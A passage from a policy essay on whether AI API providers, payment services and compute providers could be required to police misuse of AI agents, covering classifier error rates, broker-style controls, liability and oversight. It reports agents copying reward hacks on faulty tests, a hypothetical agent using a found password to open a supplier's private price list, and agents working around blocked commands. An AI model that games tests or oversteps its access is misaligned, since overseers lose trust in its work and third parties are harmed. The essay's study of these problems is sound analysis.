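- **False alarms:** 0.001 × 9,999,900 ≈ 10,000
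- **Share of alarms that are real:** 90 ÷ 10,090 ≈ 0.9%

Providers do not publish the number of harmful sessions, so the table's figure of 100 is an assumption. That figure and the 90% detection rate stay fixed while the false positive rate varies.

| False positive rate | Where the rate comes from | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.44% | Harmless test sessions in Alfano and colleagues | 544,000 | 0.02% |
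| 0.56% | Ordinary programming sessions in the same study | 56,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | The example above | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.05% | Harmless queries that Anthropic's filters refused, according to *Exstill* | 5,000 | 1.8% |
| 0.0009% | The rate at which half the alarms would be real | 90 | 50% |

Anthropic's figure is for single queries, so the rate for whole sessions would be higher. Auto mode's 0.4% false-block rate is also for single commands. If its errors were independent, 18% of sessions with 50 checked commands would include at least one false block.

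A provider can lower the false positive rate by making the check less sensitive, but the check then misses more misuse. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a classifier meant to detect when an agent is about to leak information. At one setting, it caught 82% of the leaks, but only 24% of its alarms were real, even though leaks were far more common in the test than serious misuse would be among real customers. At another setting, it flagged only 0.1% of actions in cases where the agent had refused to leak anything, but it caught only 21% of the leaks. The 90% detection rate in the example is therefore optimistic for such a low false positive rate.

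Automatic blocking can still make sense if false alarms cost little. Suppose each harmful session causes $10,000 of damage and half of the blocked wrongdoers succeed elsewhere. The check then prevents $450,000 of harm a day, so it is worthwhile only if its 10,000 daily false alarms cost less than about $45 each. If each false alarm only makes an agent try another approach, at a cost of $2, the total is $20,000 a day. If each one suspends a customer's account, at a cost of $1,000, the total is $10 million a day. The same classifier could therefore be accurate enough to justify refusing actions but not suspending accounts.

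When auto mode blocks a command, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent usually finds another way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode prompts the user. This design is sensible for an agent that has made a mistake, but a determined wrongdoer could use the explanation to try again.

Human review, the usual alternative, is expensive. At ten minutes per alarm, 10,090 alarms would occupy about 210 people working eight hours a day. Each reviewer would see a real case roughly every other day.

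People are also poor at noticing rare dangers among routine requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a programming session, the researchers replaced one approval prompt with a prompt for a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers rejected it, whereas auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

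Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers' own projects were not at risk. Trained reviewers with more time should do better. But the decline over a session suggests that having a person approve every action protects much less than it seems to, as the case of Citigroup's trader and the 711 warnings also showed.

A second automatic check could make human review more practical. In Anthropic's tests, the second stage cleared about 95% of the first stage's false alarms on the 10,000 ordinary commands and kept roughly 89% of its correct alarms on the 52 cases of overreach. If a second check did equally well in the example, about 470 false and 80 true alarms would remain, so around 15% would be real, and a dozen reviewers could handle them all. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because two classifiers that read the same text tend to make the same mistakes. Independent evidence,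 such as a complaint from a parts supplier, would help more.

### Tasks split among several providers

The monitors in Pramod and colleagues' test could read the whole conversation. If a user divides a task among several API providers, each provider sees only part of it. A fraudster could use one company's model to write to parts suppliers, another's to fill in order forms and a third's to arrange deliveries. Each provider would receive requests that an honest repair firm might also make, so it might miss the fraud even if it interpreted everything it received correctly.

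The detection rates from single conversations therefore overstate how much providers would detect in such cases. Providers could compare account details or payment cards, much as the opioid distributors now combine their sales data, but they would have to share information about many honest customers to find a few dishonest ones.

### Agents that copy one another's cheating

Agents can also influence one another without any customer planning it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. The agents had to solve programming problems, each with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. They could honestly report the fault or submit code that failed, or they could cheat by writing code just to satisfy the faulty test, which their instructions prohibited.

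When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could read a shared record of one another's work. When that record showed that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% of them cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. One mistake by an automatic check can therefore lead to many more violations.

Rejecting the cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record still cheated. They could learn from the record that the solution was unacceptable, but also how to carry it out. An operator should probably remove blocked work from any record that other agents can read, rather than only label it as rejected.

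Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Three rounds after the first exposure, 30% of agents were cheating. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. When honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, only 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds.

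The effect did not appear on a second problem, where none of the agents in the networks cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so the effect depends heavily on the model. Cheating on a programming test is also much less serious than defrauding a supplier, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

Each firm sees only its own agents, so it may not notice such copying between its agents and another firm's. An API provider whose model runs many of these agents could notice the same unusual action in several accounts within a short time. Checking each account separately would miss this pattern.

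### From simulations to real customers

The finding that limits outside the model help is the one most likely to carry over, because it does not depend on predicting what a model will do. Wang and Saxena varied the market and the agents in 15 ways, and with both controls the price never fell more than 1.1 points further than it did without agents. When they replaced the stored decisions with more than 10,000 live calls to OpenAI's model, the market crashed just as often.

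The number of agents needed for a crash is much less certain. When each agent decided on its own schedule, every one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of headline runs, but 600 did in 97%. A larger market would also need more agents. The 15% loss of business is not a forecast for real brokers either, because Nandi and colleagues' simulated market had one stock and one account under test.

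Classifiers' error rates carry over least well to other settings, because they depend on what customers are doing. In *Parallax* (2026), a security system for agents blocked none of 50 legitimate actions in its normal setting, but 18 when it applied its classifier to every type of action. The classifier had learned to recognise malicious text and mistook ordinary actions, such as sending an email, for attacks. Alfano and colleagues likewise found sessions from real use harder to classify than the ones they had generated.

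Auto mode's miss rate also depends heavily on the test. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a secondhand summary of an outside experiment, reports that auto mode missed 81% of overreaching actions in tasks that the researchers had deliberately made ambiguous. A regulator could not tell from either that figure or Anthropic's 17% how often the same check would fail for a purchasing agent.

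None of these tests measured substitution, because the simulated wrongdoers had no other provider to switch to. A 90% detection rate therefore doesn't mean that harm would fall by 90%.

A provider could learn more by running a new check on live traffic without letting it block anything. Rashie calls this "shadow mode" and proposes it as a first step. Reviewers could examine a sample of flagged sessions to estimate the false positive rate among the provider's own customers, before any of them lost work to a mistaken block. But shadow mode would not reveal what the check had missed.

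## Whether a market access rule for agents could be designed and enforced

A legislator who wanted to make such checks compulsory would have to decide which checks to require and who must run them. The market access rule lists them for brokers, and some writers think financial regulation already contains most of the rules needed for agents.

### Arguments over the financial model

Savitt argues in *The Blueprint Already Exists* that automated trading and AI agents raise the same problem, because in both cases software makes a decision for someone who may later have to justify it. Savitt points out that brokers must record how they chose where to execute an order and store records in a form nobody can alter. Clearing houses stand between buyers and sellers, and surveillance teams look for patterns that suggest manipulation.

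Savitt would put a gate in front of every consequential action an agent takes. The gate would check that a valid, current authorisation exists and that the agent has not already used it. Otherwise, it would block the action. The agent's record would include a hash, a short code computed from the text the agent had read. If anyone edited the text later, the code would no longer match.

Such a gate would stop the repair firm's agent from paying the same $18,000 invoice twice, because the first payment would use up the authorisation. It would not stop a fraudster, who would authorise an agent to spend money from stolen cards. Savitt calls the match between the two problems exact, which goes too far, because a clearing house also guarantees trades with its own money and a gate does not. Savitt does not discuss the market access rule, and ends by describing the commercial prospects of a company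 that builds such gates.

*Useful Is Not Governable* draws a more modest lesson from Knight Capital's failure. When a system can act faster than its organisation can respond, people cannot approve each action, so they have to set the conditions under which it may act in advance.

*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein 2026), a working paper for the Institute for Law & AI, divides the AI industry into seven stages, from chip makers to end users. Rules for the early stages are blunt because a cloud company knows little about what customers do with its machines. Rules for the later stages can target harmful uses but require someone to monitor them. As a starting point, the paper would place responsibility on the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. That may be the developer or the deploying company when an AI system fails unpredictably, and it may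 be the user when the misuse is deliberate.

That seems to count against a duty on suppliers, since fraud is deliberate misuse. But Curl and Rozenshtein also observe that courts often cannot reach users who are anonymous or abroad, and that control over concentrated infrastructure is more valuable when they cannot. The case for the duty rests mainly on this observation, because an API provider may be the only party a court can reach, even though it is seldom the one that can prevent a fraud at the lowest cost.

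Another objection is that gatekeeper duties could help a few companies control everyone's agents. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) expect large platforms to run most agents by default. Such a platform could watch nearly everything its users do online and block whatever it disapproved of, whether or not its rules were legitimate. They prefer agents that work only for their users and run on the user's own computer or in an encrypted private cloud. They do not discuss gatekeeper duties, but a law requiring API providers to monitor all their customers would strengthen the companies they worry about.

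They accept that a decentralised economy of agents would be riskier. To make it safer, they propose credentials that link each agent to a person or company, and independent clearinghouses that would monitor transactions between agents for fraud and collusion. Like Savitt's gate, a clearinghouse could check what an agent is about to do without reading everything that led up to it. A duty based on such checks would require much less surveillance than one based on reading customers' conversations.

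### Which broker controls carry over

The table adapts the main controls on brokers, including the kill switch from the EU rules, to purchasing agents and lists the party best placed to run each one.

| Control on brokers | Equivalent for an agent | Who could run it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit threshold | Spending cap | Payment service | An operator can use several cards |
| Size and burst limits | Limits on each payment, and on messages or requests per minute | Payment, email and API services | One slow action can still do great harm |
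| Duplicate check | Block on repeated payments | Payment service | Small changes in the amount defeat it |
| Authorised users | Verified operator, with a separate access key for each agent | API and compute providers | The operator may serve thousands of unknown users |
| Surveillance and records | Logs of actions, with a review of unusual patterns | API provider and operator | Each sees only part of the activity |
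| Kill switch | Suspension of the agent's key or payment credential | API provider and payment service | It cannot reverse completed actions |
| Executive certification | Annual sign-off on the controls | Senior executive at each provider | The review behind it may be superficial |
| Check that an order meets legal requirements | No general equivalent | Nobody | Legality often depends on facts outside the request |

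Spending caps would transfer well from brokerage to agents, but an API provider cannot reliably enforce them, because an agent's payments do not pass through the provider the way a client's orders pass through a broker. Suppose the repair firm's program has a tool called "submit order" that needs only an order number. The API provider sees a request to submit order 7 but not the price, which is in the firm's own database. The payment service sees the price whatever the firm calls its tools.

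For money, then, the payment service is in the broker's position. Curl and Rozenshtein count it among the "enabling platforms", which they describe as the last major chokepoint before harm occurs. These companies already follow rules on consumer protection and money laundering, but they often cannot tell whether a person or an agent is making a purchase. Curl and Rozenshtein mention Zittrain's proposal that agents carry identifying credentials, like licence plates, though people with harmful plans would be the least likely to use them. A payment service could partly avoid this problem by offering low-limit cards for agents. An operator who gave an agent an ordinary card instead would at least remain under the ordinary limits.

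The rule that a broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of its checks also matters for agents. If the repair firm gives its agent the full login to its bank account, the agent may be able to raise its own spending cap, just as Wedbush's clients could change their risk settings. The agent should have a credential that can spend money but cannot change the limits.

A market access rule for agents could not set a general limit on harm. A broker can compare an order's price with the last trade, but there is no similar number for the harm in a message. An email with the words "pay by Friday or we will publish the documents" is probably extortion, while "pay by Friday or we will go to court" is ordinary debt collection if the debt exists and may be fraud if it does not. The API provider can read the email but has no record of the debt. A rule could still require the provider to refuse specific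 things it can recognise from the text, such as a request for working ransomware. For everything else, the rule has to require steps that the provider can take and an examiner can verify.

### The purchasing agent under the duty

Suppose a statute divided the controls on the repair firm's agent as follows. The numbers are illustrative.

| Party | Duty |
|---|---|
| API provider | Verify the firm, give the agent its own key, and review credible complaints within three days |
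| Compute provider | Verify the account holder and record which customer used which IP address |
| Payment service | Allow at most $2,000 per payment and $5,000 per week; hold the first payment to a new account; block a repeated amount to the same payee within a week |
| Operator | Choose the agent's tools, approve new payees and keep the full log |

On Monday the agent orders forty sets of brake pads for $1,180 from a supplier the firm has used before. The API provider recognises the agent's key, the payment is within both limits, and nobody has to approve anything.

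Then a fault makes the program lose its record of the payment. It tries to pay the same $1,180 again, and the payment service blocks the duplicate. If the program added a few cents to each new attempt, the duplicate check would miss them, but the weekly cap would allow only four payments in total. The firm would have to recover about $3,540 from its supplier, which would be inconvenient but not ruinous.

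On Wednesday a fraudster sends the fake invoice with new bank details, this time for $1,900. The amount is below the per-payment limit and within what is left of the weekly cap after Monday's payment. The invoice looks plausible to the API provider. The payment service holds the payment because the account is new, and asks the firm to confirm it. This stops the fraud if someone phones the supplier on a number the firm already had, but not if a busy mechanic taps "approve" without checking.

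The agent finds a password in an email and uses it to open another supplier's private price list, an action to which no spending limit applies. The API provider might notice the password in the text, but cannot be sure that the firm lacks permission to use it. The compute provider records only a connection to a website. The supplier discovers the intrusion a week later and traces the IP address to the firm through the compute provider's records. The duty did not prevent this harm, but it gave the supplier someone to hold responsible.

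If the operator is the fraudster who buys parts with stolen cards, 40 cards would allow up to $200,000 a week, because the spending caps apply to each card separately. A broker leaves the same gap when it runs a separate credit check at each exchange. The API provider's duty to review complaints would limit losses more effectively. In the earlier example, a supplier complained on day 20 and then lost another $100,000 by day 60, or $2,500 a day. Suspending the agent on day 23 would prevent $92,500 of that loss. If the fraudster had an even chance of resuming immediately through another provider, the expected saving would be half as much.

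### Supervising the providers

Curl and Rozenshtein suggest judging whether a government can enforce a rule by asking whether anyone can observe compliance, which agency will do so, and whether the consequences are enough to deter violations. They warn that an unenforceable rule may be worse than none, because it creates an illusion of oversight and burdens only the companies that obey.

Two AI companies have recently let outsiders observe them from the inside. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, but *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the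 company cannot veto publication.

The first results show how much the power to redact matters. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been removed. It had less freedom in June, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report.

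OpenAI started its own programme on 16 November with four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their access is narrower and mostly temporary:

- Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) notes that the organisation may publicly explain the limits of its work.
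- Transluce has a six-week pilot to review OpenAI's internal tests of how its models behave, as described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme but points out that it does not meet OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators employee-level access.

These arrangements show that outsiders can work inside an AI company and examine confidential material, but they are a weak precedent for enforcement. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff, has social ties to people at the companies it evaluates, and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. A bank, by contrast, cannot dismiss its government supervisors. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also warns that evaluators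 may achieve little if companies give their findings no weight in decisions. The work described so far concerns models and how companies develop them, and nobody has yet announced a similar team to examine how well a provider verifies operators or handles complaints about their agents.

A regulator could test how a provider handles complaints without reading millions of private conversations. It could open test accounts with the provider and send in complaints about them, some justified and some invented. If the provider handled 80 of 100 test complaints correctly and on time, its true rate would probably be between about 72% and 88%. The invented complaints would show how often it suspends innocent customers. Unlike a review of written policies, the test would reveal whether a provider ignores complaints, though it would reveal little about sophisticated attackers.

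The provider would also have to keep records of who opened each account, what complaints arrived and what its staff did about them. An executive could then certify a specific set of results. A statute should list what the review behind that certification must cover, to prevent another as empty as Wedbush's.

It is harder to find an agency to enforce the rule than to find something for it to inspect. US bank regulators revised their model risk guidance in April 2026 but excluded generative and agentic AI because both are new and changing quickly, according to *Agent Risk Management*. FINRA expects brokers to track what their AI agents do and keep logs of prompts and outputs, as Savitt notes, but it has no authority over the companies that supply the models.

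The staff need not be large. Six examiners at each of ten large API providers would be 60 people, and sending two examiners to each of 500 smaller companies for two weeks a year would take about 43 more. Hiring people who understand both AI systems and financial crime, and paying them enough to stay, would probably be harder than funding about 100 posts.

California's SB 53 allows civil penalties of up to $1 million for breaches such as failing to report a safety incident, which is very little for a leading AI company. Curl and Rozenshtein cite research that the certainty of punishment deters much more than its severity, so frequent inspections may achieve more than a higher maximum fine. Unlike brokers, API providers have no licence for regulators to revoke. A statute could instead bar a persistent offender from accepting new customers until it has repaired its controls. That would hurt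 a growing company more than a fine, without interrupting its existing customers' agents.

### Where refused operators can go

A broker's clients have few ways around the market access rule, because they can reach the exchange only through a broker. Operators of AI agents would have many more ways around a similar rule.

Models that anyone can download are not far behind the best ones. DeepSeek, which publishes the parameters of its models, said in April that its new V4 was three to six months behind the leading models (Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*). An operator that every API provider refused could therefore download a comparable model before long. For many frauds, the operator would not have to wait, because writing emails to parts suppliers and filling in order forms does not require the latest model.

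| Route | Why it is open | What could narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| Another API provider | Providers do not all run the same checks | The same duty for all of them |
| Reseller or cloud platform | Several companies may sell access to one model | A duty on whoever holds the customer's account |
| Open-weight model on rented chips | A single server can run many agents | Identity checks by compute providers |
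| Open-weight model on the operator's own machine | Nobody else runs the model | Controls at payment and other outside services |
| Foreign provider | National regulators have limited reach | Agreements between governments |

Careful drafting could largely close the first two routes. The duty should apply to any company that runs a model for paying customers, whether or not it developed the model. Otherwise a company could host DeepSeek's models for customers OpenAI had refused. Resellers would need the same duty towards their own customers.

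Market concentration helps with the third route. Curl and Rozenshtein note that Amazon, Microsoft and Google operate the infrastructure that most AI developers use and are all headquartered in the United States. A regulator could therefore reach much of the market by supervising a few companies. But someone who needs one server has far more providers to choose from than someone training a frontier model. Curl and Rozenshtein also expect heavy requirements to push customers towards less regulated providers abroad, and rules that bind only established companies may move business to less scrupulous ones.

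Kapoor and colleagues regard the freedom to leave a provider as an advantage. They want governments to support open models and affordable computing power so that people do not depend on a few platforms. But the same freedom lets a fraudster leave a provider that has started asking questions, and no rule on API providers can preserve it for legitimate users while denying it to fraudsters.

There is little evidence on how many refused operators switch. A provider that bans a customer rarely learns what the customer did next, and the gap between models shows only that switching is possible. A lazy or unskilled fraudster may give up rather than run a model themselves. A regulator could learn more by asking providers to share, in coded form, the payment details and identity documents behind banned accounts, and counting how many reappear elsewhere. This count would miss anyone who used new documents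 or an open-weight model, so the true share would be higher.

Until someone measures the effect of a duty on API providers alone, it is safest to assume that it would not hold back skilled operators for long. It would most affect abilities that only the newest models have, and the many people who want a service that simply works. The controls at the payment service would work whichever model the operator chose.

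### Choosing a liability rule

The fraud with stolen cards also shows how four possible liability rules differ. Suppose the fraudster steals $2,500 a day, so losses reach $50,000 when the complaint arrives on day 20, $57,500 on day 23 and $150,000 on day 60. Suppose also that the law lets victims recover purely financial losses and that the fraudster never switches providers.

| Liability rule | Provider suspends the agent on day 23 | Provider ignores the complaint until day 60 |
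|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Pays $57,500 | Pays $150,000 |
| Negligence | Probably pays nothing, but a court decides later | Pays about $92,500 |
| Negligence with a safe harbour for specified controls | Pays nothing | Loses the protection and pays about $92,500 |
| Duty limited to high-risk capabilities | Pays nothing | Pays nothing |

Hamdani's objection applies to strict liability, because even the careful provider pays $57,500 and would recover it from honest customers. Curl and Rozenshtein suggest a narrow role for a related rule, joint and several liability, under which a victim can collect the full amount from any one of the responsible companies. They think it may suit harms that don't depend on context, such as generating images of child sexual abuse. The customer's reason for wanting such an image doesn't matter, so nobody has to judge an ambiguous request.

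A negligence rule produces better results in both columns, but providers would have to learn from lawsuits what counts as reasonable care, much as brokers learned from penalties. A safe harbour defines it in advance. A provider that verified the operator, issued a separate key, reviewed the complaint within three days and kept the records would owe nothing, even if its decision was wrong.

A safe harbour has value only if a provider would otherwise be liable. Under today's law, one for API providers would give them little reason to comply, as with the copyright safe harbour after *Cox v. Sony*. The list of controls would also go out of date, and a provider might keep using the listed controls after fraudsters had learned to avoid them. A regulator could revise the list every year and withdraw protection from a provider that knew a listed control had stopped working.

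A duty limited to high-risk capabilities, such as finding serious software vulnerabilities, would affect few customers, and the potential harm is large enough to justify expensive checks. But it would not protect the repair firm's suppliers from ordinary fraud. Each capability would also belong on the list only until open-weight models had it, which could be a few months, based on DeepSeek's estimate.

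Negligence with a safe harbour is therefore the best basis for the general duty, with stricter identity checks before anyone can use the most dangerous capabilities. A small provider might still be unable to pay a large judgment. Curl and Rozenshtein mention compulsory insurance as one answer, though insurers have little experience of how often such losses occur.

### Privacy, wrongful refusals, competition and political pressure

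Records detailed enough to help investigators also threaten privacy. The repair firm's requests may contain customers' addresses and its private negotiations with suppliers. Curl and Rozenshtein also warn that detailed tracking on cloud servers could expose trade secrets. A statute could reduce the risk by requiring the API provider, for example, to delete the text of requests after 30 days but keep the time of each request, the agent's key and a hash of the text for two years. The firm would keep its own copy of the text and, in a dispute, could use the hash to prove that the copy was unaltered. Investigators would still lose some evidence, because a fraudster would delete its copy.

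Providers that fear liability will also refuse some honest customers. On the largest platforms, even low error rates affect millions of transactions, and most alarms about rare misuse are false. The duty should therefore be to take the mildest step that would prevent the harm. After a doubtful complaint about the repair firm, the payment service could block the agent's payments to new accounts but let it keep buying from known suppliers. The API provider has fewer intermediate options, because it can refuse a reply but cannot supervise the payment. It should still offer a quick appeal, and the regulator should penalise it for mishandling invented complaints as well as real ones. Some blameless firms would still lose a few days' work.

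Compliance costs would favour large companies. If a provider had to spend $92,000 a year, as the SEC's estimates imply for an average broker, that would be 92 cents per customer for a company with 100,000 customers and $920 for one with 100. Small providers could have simpler duties until they reached a certain volume of use, but fraudsters would then seek them out. A shared identity service might work better, because an operator could verify itself once and use the result with every provider. This would also make it easier for honest customers to change providers, which answers part of Kapoor and colleagues' concern about lock-in. Providers should not be allowed to use what they learn from these checks to compete with their customers.

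Political pressure is harder to guard against. A government that can tell providers whom to refuse could use that power against a newspaper or an opposition party. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that officials could cut off companies that the governing party dislikes, or use access to computing power as leverage for unrelated purposes. A regulator could be allowed to set controls without being allowed to choose targets. It could decide how quickly providers must review complaints and check that they comply, while any order to refuse a particular customer would need written reasons and prompt court approval. Providers could publish the number of such orders they receive.

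These limits would not prevent quiet pressure, such as a phone call from an official to an executive whose company wants a government contract. Requiring providers to tell suspended customers the reason would make it riskier to give in to such pressure, because a customer could challenge a false reason in court. The requirement would offer less protection against a provider that openly refuses a customer because of the provider's own political views, since private companies are generally free to choose whom they serve.
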